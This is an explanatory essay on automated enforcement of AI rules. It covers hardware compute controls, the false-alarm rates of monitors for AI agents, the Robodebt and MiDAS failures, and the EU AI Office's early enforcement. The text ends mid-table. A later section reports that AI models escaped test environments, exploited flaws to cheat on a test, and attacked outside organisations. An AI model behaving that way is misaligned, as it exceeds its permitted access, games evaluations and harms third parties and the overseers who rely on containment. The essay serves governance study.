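# Automated enforcement of AI rules and who controls it

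## What automated enforcement is and what it means to control it

Automated enforcement is enforcement in which software, hardware or AI does at least one of four jobs: detecting a breach of a rule, judging it, imposing the sanction, or hearing the appeal. Red-light cameras are a familiar example. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes how a camera photographs a car that enters a junction on red, a program finds the registered owner from the number plate, and the system prints and posts a ticket. A police officer may glance at the result.

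Regulators, companies and treaty designers increasingly propose similar systems to enforce rules on AI itself. Some of these rules limit what frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, may build. Others limit the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as e-mail, payment services and web browsers. Export rules and proposed treaties cover compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The proposals vary widely in maturity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a range from administrative controls already in use to enforcement built into chips, which remains largely theoretical.

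Even an enforcement system that works as intended gives someone power over the people it polices. That power may belong to the ministry that sets the system's thresholds, the company that runs it, or the supplier that can update it.

### The five steps of enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues divided law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and counted both the trial and the sentence as analysis. To see who controls a system, it helps to divide the process into smaller steps and to include writing the rule and hearing the appeal as separate ones, since different people may control them.

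Suppose a law forbids developers from using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train one model without a permit, and a company exceeds that limit by 30%.

| Step | Done by people | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | A legislature sets the limit, and a regulator explains what counts towards it | Engineers turn the limit into code, or an AI system drafts and revises it |
| Detecting a breach | An inspector reads the company's records, or an employee reports it | Chips count their own operations and report the total |
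| Judging it | An official hears the company's explanation and decides | A program compares the total with the limit |
| Imposing a sanction | The regulator fines the company or orders it to stop | The chips halt the run, or the system issues a fine |
| Hearing an appeal | A court reviews the decision and can reverse it | A second program re-examines the logs and confirms or lifts the sanction |

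Although the limit is a single number, turning it into code requires decisions about what to count. Someone must decide whether a run that crashed halfway and started again counts once or twice, and whether later training of the finished model adds to the total. An official can settle such questions as they come up, but whoever writes the code has to settle them before the first run begins.

Professional baseball had a similar problem with a rule that seemed just as clear. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines the seven years that Major League Baseball spent automating the strike zone, the box above home plate through which a pitch must pass to count as a strike. The rulebook sets the top and bottom of the box by the batter's stance, but the league's cameras could not measure stance reliably, so the automated zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height.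 The league chose those percentages partly by watching how they changed the rate of strikeouts, because fans wanted more action. It also replaced the rulebook's three-dimensional box with a plane at the middle of the plate, because the full box had counted some curveballs as strikes that umpires customarily called balls. Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. The same would probably be true of a training limit, in which case whoever controlled the counting code would have a good deal of control over the limit.

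In the league's 2026 season, human umpires call every pitch, and a team that disagrees can appeal to the software, whose decision is final. Most proposals for AI assume the opposite order, in which software flags possible violations and a person reviews them. When the league surveyed players and coaches in 2024, 54% preferred the appeal system, 38% wanted human umpires alone and 8% wanted software to make every call.

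Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that police would be lenient and would miss most offenders, so perfect enforcement makes the same law harsher. They would therefore keep some human slowness in automated enforcement by preserving or adding human judgment at one step whenever a machine takes over another. The argument is strongest for offences like running a red light, where one missed offender does little harm. It is weaker for a training limit written out of fear that a single breach could do great harm. Even there, a chip that halts a training run by mistake can delay a company by weeks before anyone hears its side.

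### Verification, rulesets and discretion

Verification means showing another party that a rule has been kept, but it cannot stop a breach. In the training example, the company's chips would produce a trustworthy statement of the total, but the oversized run would still go ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which studies a proposed security processor attached to AI chips, points out that verification therefore depends on some other threat, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. Verification does little against a smuggler beyond the reach of such threats, whereas a chip with built-in enforcement would stop at the limit even in the smuggler's hands.

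Aarne and Petrie divide enforcement mechanisms into two kinds. A ruleset mechanism uses rules fixed in advance to block the same actions for every user. For example, a rule might prevent any chip from training a model above a set limit unless the model has passed certain safety checks. A discretionary mechanism lets some authority restrict or switch off a particular user as it chooses. The usual example is an operating licence, an expiring cryptographic permission that the authority can decline to renew. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, notes that a licence required even for ordinary use is in effect a remote off-switch.

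The same work argues that a common ruleset gives its makers no easy way to exert arbitrary power over one actor. That is true of the mechanism but less true of the politics around it, since a limit set just below the size of run that only one company can afford would apply to everyone but restrict only that company. Some designs fall between the two kinds. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, which shuts a chip down unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved server. The server's owner can choose where chips work but cannot single out individual chips.

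Rulesets also have a technical limit. A chip can count operations, but it cannot detect whether a search for flaws in a computer system serves the system's owner or an attacker, because the computation is the same in both cases. Aarne and Petrie accept that no ruleset will simply detect malice, and they suggest combining rules with verification and, in some cases, discretion. An authority may therefore end up deciding case by case even in a scheme built around fixed rules, the most ambitious version of which uses chips that carry rules signed by several states.

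### Why automate at all

The simplest reason to automate enforcement is that there are many AI models and few people to oversee them. One public leaderboard hosted more than 2,000 language models when Kim, Garg and colleagues used its data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), and the European Union's AI Office has a small staff to oversee many developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made an early argument based on cost, saying that enforcement through chips could reduce the need for expensive physical enforcement. It also called the idea highly speculative and recommended keeping traditional methods alongside it.

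Speed is another reason to automate enforcement. An agent can choose its own means to a goal, recruit other AI systems to help and make payments before anyone checks what it is doing. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that supervision after the fact then becomes ineffective for managing risk. They examined the EU's AI Act and three areas of British regulation (online platforms, data protection and financial services). The spread of regulatory regimes is a further reason to automate. A company that sells in many countries has to satisfy different rules in each, and software can apply them more cheaply than a new team of lawyers for each country can.

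Reed and colleagues worry about autonomous AI because the people responsible for it often cannot foresee what it will do. This complicates the speed argument, because the same concern applies to an AI system that polices other AI systems. Such a system may also have wide discretion. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

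### What small error rates do at scale

Suppose AI agents run 10 million sessions and break a rule in 100 of them. A detector that catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions would find 99 of the breaches, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would keep ten people busy for most of a year.

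Tests of real detectors rarely show this, because their designers fill the test sets with attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. They calculated that if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, a detector that scored 0.879 on a common measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one. At the one-in-100,000 rate of the example above, the same detector would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failed agent tasks. The detector's flags were right at least 97% of the time in data where 87% of the runs had failed,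 but only about 6% of them would be right at a failure rate of 1%.

The obvious remedy is a second check. If it has the same error rates and looks only at what the first detector flagged, it leaves about 98 breaches and 1,000 false alarms, which a small team can handle. This works only if the second detector's errors are independent of the first's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general case. For two checkers that each go wrong at rate p, with a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate at which both go wrong on the same item is

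p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With p at 1% and ρ at zero, this gives the 1,000 false alarms. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge the same factual claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, the formula gives about 26,000 false alarms that survive the second check. If the two detectors make exactly the same mistakes, all 100,000 survive. Agent logs differ from factual claims, so 0.25 is only a rough guide, but zero looks like a poor assumption.

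Buying the second detector from another supplier helps only somewhat. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, based on the models' internal activity rather than their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would cut the surviving false alarms from about 37,000 to 27,000. Using better detectors may not restore independence either. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. A human reviewer might be more independent, at least at first, but Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who review an AI system's suggestions will come to rubber-stamp them.

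Operators can also make a detector less sensitive, and in practice they may have little choice. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to human reviewers. That is at most one session in 10,000, far below the 1% in the example. The number of alerts doesn't show how many breaches the monitor missed. *Structural Baselines Matter* recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. This is sensible, but it means that the number of breaches that go unpunished depends partly on the size of the review team.

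### Accountability, capture and concentration of power

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences. Reed and colleagues, following earlier legal work, argue that this requires the same party to have both knowledge and control. AI supply chains tend to separate the two, since only the developer knows the model's weaknesses and only the customer knows how it will be used. Officials may even welcome the confusion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that an opaque system can hide choices about values that belong in democratic debate.

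An enforcer is captured when it serves those it should police, or another private interest, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was what normally happened to regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and an industry knows more than its regulator, and AI has all three conditions. Capture can happen without bribes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists other routes: gaps in expertise, staff who move between regulator and industry, and the power to set the agenda. Automation adds another route, because an agency that depends on a supplier for its AI may find it hard to act against that supplier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this vendor capture.

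Concentration of power occurs when a few people, companies or governments gain control over decisions that many used to share, and the rest lose the means to contest them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can happen while the technology behaves just as its operators intend, so a more accurate detector does not protect against it. The paper also does not treat wide access to AI as automatically safe. It says the consequences depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and how institutions divide authority in practice.

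### Six questions about control

Anyone can put the same six questions to a benefits agency's fraud software, a company's monitor or a chip with a licence lock.

1. What does one more developer or country cost? Automation promises a figure near zero, but false alarms grow with the number of sessions, and people usually have to read them.
2. Who writes the rules? This includes the engineers who turn a legal limit into code and whoever sets the threshold for an alarm.
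3. Who sees the data? Detection may need access to trade secrets, private messages or the location of every chip.
4. Who can change or stop the system? A supplier with the right to send updates may hold this power without any mention of it in law.
5. Who can overrule it? Reversing one wrong decision is a different power from switching the whole system off, and a person facing a sanction needs the first.
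6. Who answers for its errors? Somebody has to find the people whom the system wrongly punished, repay them, and have both the knowledge and the authority to fix the fault.

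## Two automated enforcement systems that failed: Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS

Governments automated the policing of benefit claimants well before anyone proposed doing the same for AI developers. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS failed so badly that courts and inquiries obtained the internal records, which show who wrote the rules, who objected and who could have stopped each system. Both systems compared two sets of income records, without using machine learning, and issued a demand for money if the records didn't match and the person didn't explain the mismatch in time.

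### How Robodebt created debts

Australia sets many benefits each fortnight according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From about July 2015, the Department of Human Services took income figures from the tax office that covered a longer period, often a whole year. It divided the income evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

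Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a job from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. She has no income in those months and truthfully reports none. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all, even though she owes nothing.

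Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time work rarely do. Averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department asked the person to explain a mismatch before treating it as a debt. If the person gave no explanation, or one that did not satisfy the department, the averaged figure stood. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier.

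Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt required the people it accused to disprove the debt. The program could produce each additional accusation at almost no cost, while each person accused had to spend hours finding evidence. The government collected from those who failed to find it.

The government later admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. When officials recalculated the debts from real income records, they found that some of these people did owe something, but the averaged figures could not show which ones.

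### Why nobody stopped Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging or legal risk. It stated that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

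These details come from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. The Federal Court quoted its findings at length. The Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed within weeks. It also described how his promise to be a "welfare cop" and the drive for savings put pressure on officials at every level. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

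In the Commission's view, it was clear by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the government ran it for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. A review tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Its rulings could help the people who appealed, but the department kept using the method against everyone else. In practice, nobody outside the government could halt the whole system until a class action reached the courts.

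The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, the month that lawyers filed the class action. A year later it agreed to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the Royal Commission made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement. They argued that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

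In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The parties settled, so no court tried the claim against the officials, but the judge thought it was stronger for the period after 2017. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or submit evidence of greater losses. The settlement also covers some relatives of people who died partly because of a Robodebt. The court expects the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, well over the savings cabinet had been promised.

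### How MiDAS decided that people had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency had borrowed heavily during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and the state's auditor had found that it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A software company, FAST Enterprises, configured MiDAS, and a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project. The agency itself wrote the decision rules, which it called logic trees.

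The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how a fully automated case proceeded:

1. The program compared employers' wage records with the claimant's reports and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
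3. If no reply came, the program found that the claimant had deliberately deceived the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
4. The program demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began to intercept tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

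MiDAS also averaged income. In an earlier opinion in the same case, the US District Court described a practice of spreading a claimant's quarterly income over every week of the quarter, even when the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some weeks.

Fraud requires intent, and the court found that nothing in MiDAS's programming could establish it. The program instead treated failure to answer a questionnaire as evidence of intent. This was poor evidence, because many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo, who claimed benefits in the first half of 2013, did not answer a questionnaire that the system posted in May 2014. A year later MiDAS sent her a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's e-mails and left its letters unread, which was careless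 but hardly evidence that she had lied about her job two years before.

CSG had advised the agency to tell claimants that silence would count against them, but the agency's new questionnaire left that warning out. CSG had also advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, with an examiner reviewing each one. But under CSG's proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have given busy examiners a reason to agree.

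### How many of the findings were wrong

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review covered 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had also taken part. These reversals total about 44,000.

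The gap between the error rates of 85% and 44% is some evidence that investigators helped, although the agency may have sent them stronger cases. Even so, a 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud. The rate may have been this high partly because the staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the program, and a human check adds little if the reviewer has to apply the rule that caused the error.

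According to the agency, most of the people it cleared of fraud had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. If that is right, MiDAS was much better at finding discrepancies than at identifying fraud. The agency could have asked for the overpayments back without accusing anyone of fraud or adding a penalty.

Appeal results had already shown that something was wrong. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). But the agency counted only 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that nobody appealed, so about one case in fourteen had an independent check. The waiting list for all benefit appeals, fraud and otherwise, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

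Appealing on time did not always protect people either. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested promptly. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the hearing office returned his case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 and accepted only in September, after he had sued, that he had been eligible all along.

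### Why MiDAS ran for almost two years

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, received an update on the MiDAS project every week or two and had the authority to change it. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court noted in a 2021 ruling that the record did not show whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey testified that she knew of no real problems until staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. She then had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015.

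The following month an official at the US Department of Labor warned her that federal rules did not allow an automated system to decide fraud cases. The agency replied that it could find no such limit. In November the department formally found a violation.

The agency had divided the work among its lower-level staff so finely that few of them could see the whole process. The head of the unit that collected overpayments said she had never heard of the 93% error rate and had no power to stop a collection. When people rang her unit to dispute the accusation itself, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

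Michigan issued refunds fairly quickly compared with Robodebt. By February 2019 it had returned more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still looking for about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Michigan Public (2017) reported that prosecutors had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Compensation for lost homes, bankruptcies and ruined credit took much longer.

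### What the American courts decided

In 2017 the agency settled a first federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collections under the automated system and review its past findings. Michigan's legislature later banned fraud findings that rest solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

Cahoo and four others sued the contractors and individual officials. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the region let their main claim proceed, holding that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state took their benefits or tax refunds, according to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Four years later the same court ruled for Moffett-Massey and Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, which FindLaw published. By then the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before they lost any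 money. American officials are immune from damages unless they break clearly established law, and the judges found no earlier case similar enough to have given the two fair warning. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

Bauserman's suit against the state itself went better. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors before allowing damages, and would have refused them in this case. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. But Dwyer (2022) reported that the settlement covered only people from whom the state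 had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman filed his suit. About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused shared the payment. Many of the others had lost their money before that date, when they may not have known that the system was at fault.

### Technological due process

Due process is the principle that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes their liberty or property. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied it to automated decisions in *Technological Due Process* (2008), five years before MiDAS went live. She observed that automated systems both make rules and decide individual cases, without the safeguards the law requires for either. Programmers can change a policy when they turn it into code, and the public gets no chance to comment on the change. People affected by a decision may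 get no usable explanation because the system kept no record of the reasons for it.

Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers should learn how readily people defer to computers and should explain in writing how much they relied on one. Agencies should publish their code, test it and invite comment on the rules in it, and should not automate decisions that call for discretion. American courts usually weigh the expense of an extra safeguard against its value to people in the claimant's position. Citron argued that a safeguard built into software is largely a one-off expense but protects everyone whose case the system decides, so courts should be more willing to require it.

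Most of this applies directly to MiDAS. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive takes judgment, so Citron's approach would not have left it to software. The case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, also shows the value of a log. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided that Mendyk committed fraud. But the US District Court noticed that the system's log marked each stage of the decision "batch", its label for automatic steps. The stages had taken a few seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. Without the log, it would have been hard to challenge the agency's account.

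Her proposals would probably have done less against Robodebt. Officials already had advice that averaging might be unlawful, and they kept it out of the proposal cabinet saw. An audit trail would have recorded thousands of correctly executed but unlawful calculations. Publishing the rule before the launch might have helped more, since welfare lawyers outside government would have recognised averaging at once. The Royal Commission also recommended a body empowered to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard. Such a body would be useful mainly if it could see legal advice as well as code, and order an agency to stop.

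### How far the lesson carries to AI

Unlike Michigan's unemployed, frontier developers employ lawyers who would read an automated notice the day it arrived and would probably challenge the legal basis of the whole scheme as well as the individual finding. If a regulator polices only a dozen such companies, ordinary appeals could expose a bad rule within months. The regulator is more likely to fail by giving way too easily to a company with a bigger legal budget.

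It is sometimes fair to make the accused party produce the evidence. A company that trains a large model has complete records of its own computing, and the regulator does not. Asking the company to show that it stayed below a limit is therefore reasonable, unlike asking a former student for old payslips. The danger is in treating a missing answer as proof of a breach, particularly where the penalty depends on intent. Even a large company would need a hearing soon after any sanction that takes effect immediately. In an emergency, a regulator might have to halt a training run before hearing from the company, but it could commit to holding the hearing within days.

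Small developers would have more in common with the benefit claimants. A regulator might scan thousands of published models and automatically send a questionnaire to anyone whose model seems to lack the required documents. A volunteer who released a model three years ago and no longer reads the project's mail could miss the deadline, as Cahoo did. The regulator could avoid much of this by confirming that the message had reached a person and by having an official decide every case where nobody replied.

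Individual users are probably the most exposed. When an AI company's monitoring software closes an account for suspected misuse, the company holds the logs, and the user may not know which conversation led to the closure. American constitutional due process generally binds governments and those acting for them, so a company that enforces its own terms of service owes the user only what contract and consumer law require. Michigan and Australia collected money from people they wrongly accused, whereas a company that bans a paying customer by mistake loses revenue. The company therefore has a reason to correct errors that affect large customers, but much less reason to spend an employee's time on an appeal from someone who uses the free version.

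## The EU AI Office: a small regulator for many developers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that polices general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires every provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

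### What the Office can do to a developer

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or have outside experts do so. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

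Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or ignores an order under Article 93.

The Commission set out the procedure in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's evaluators can ask for every kind of access that the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they do. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. However, it also leaves the company without its own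 record if it disputes the result. In Michigan, a system log contradicted the agency's account of how it had decided Kristen Mendyk's case.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to hear the company afterwards.

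According to PPC Land, full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Frontier developers replace their models often, so this delay probably matters most for older models that smaller companies still offer.

### A small staff and late national authorities

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

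Suppose one thorough evaluation takes four people three months. Then 36 people could complete 36 evaluations a year if they did nothing else. A dozen developers that each released one major model a quarter would require 48. The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, but most of them have academic jobs.

The Office can save staff time by asking many companies the same questions. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that it would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The Office can also let companies do more of the work. The Act states the duties of general-purpose providers in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act leaves providers a lot of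 discretion and gives industry a large role in setting standards, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also doubt that occasional inspections are enough for agents, and think governments are struggling to pay for the expertise that proper supervision requires.

The Office also has to share enforcement with national authorities, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. Suppose a Spanish company builds a travel-booking agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent tricks customers into thinking they are talking to a person. The Spanish authorities would police the agent and the AI Office would police the model. If OpenAI itself sold the agent, the Office would police both. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay intervention, because an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the product built around it.

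Member states had until August 2025 to set up a single contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which national authorities will mostly enforce, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gives the late countries more time to prepare but no extra staff.

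### The first requests and the escaped agents

On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers, under the title "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, wrote that the requests were not as simple as their title suggested. Mätzler inferred that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documents, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

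By then the Office had a harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reported that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

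According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. When the Scientific Panel met Virkkunen in October, its members were concerned that many such incidents might go unreported.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office some documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. People interviewed by Bloomberg said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

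Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies, had not disclosed their contents, and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Legal experts were already questioning the reach of the EU's powers in September, as Soares reported. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the dispute over the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as a product in service. An anonymous Commission official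 accepted that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

On that reading, the Office could punish a company after an escape but could not order it to fix a weak test environment beforehand, when an order would do the most good. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the case had suggested another legal route to Bloomberg, which is that the incidents might show the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This approach would cover earlier conduct, but it would also narrow the exemption further.

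A recall might not help much either, because the company could still test the model internally after withdrawing it from customers. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

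The enforcement the Commission has described so far consists of officials asking questions and assessing the answers. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case. Software could have helped officials compare the replies, but it could not have settled what the research exemption means.

### What the Office could automate under its existing powers

Several of the Office's tasks are repetitive enough for software, though each leads to a decision that a person should make.

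| Task | What software could do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | Find missing answers and compare them with earlier reports | Whether a wrong or missing answer was negligent |
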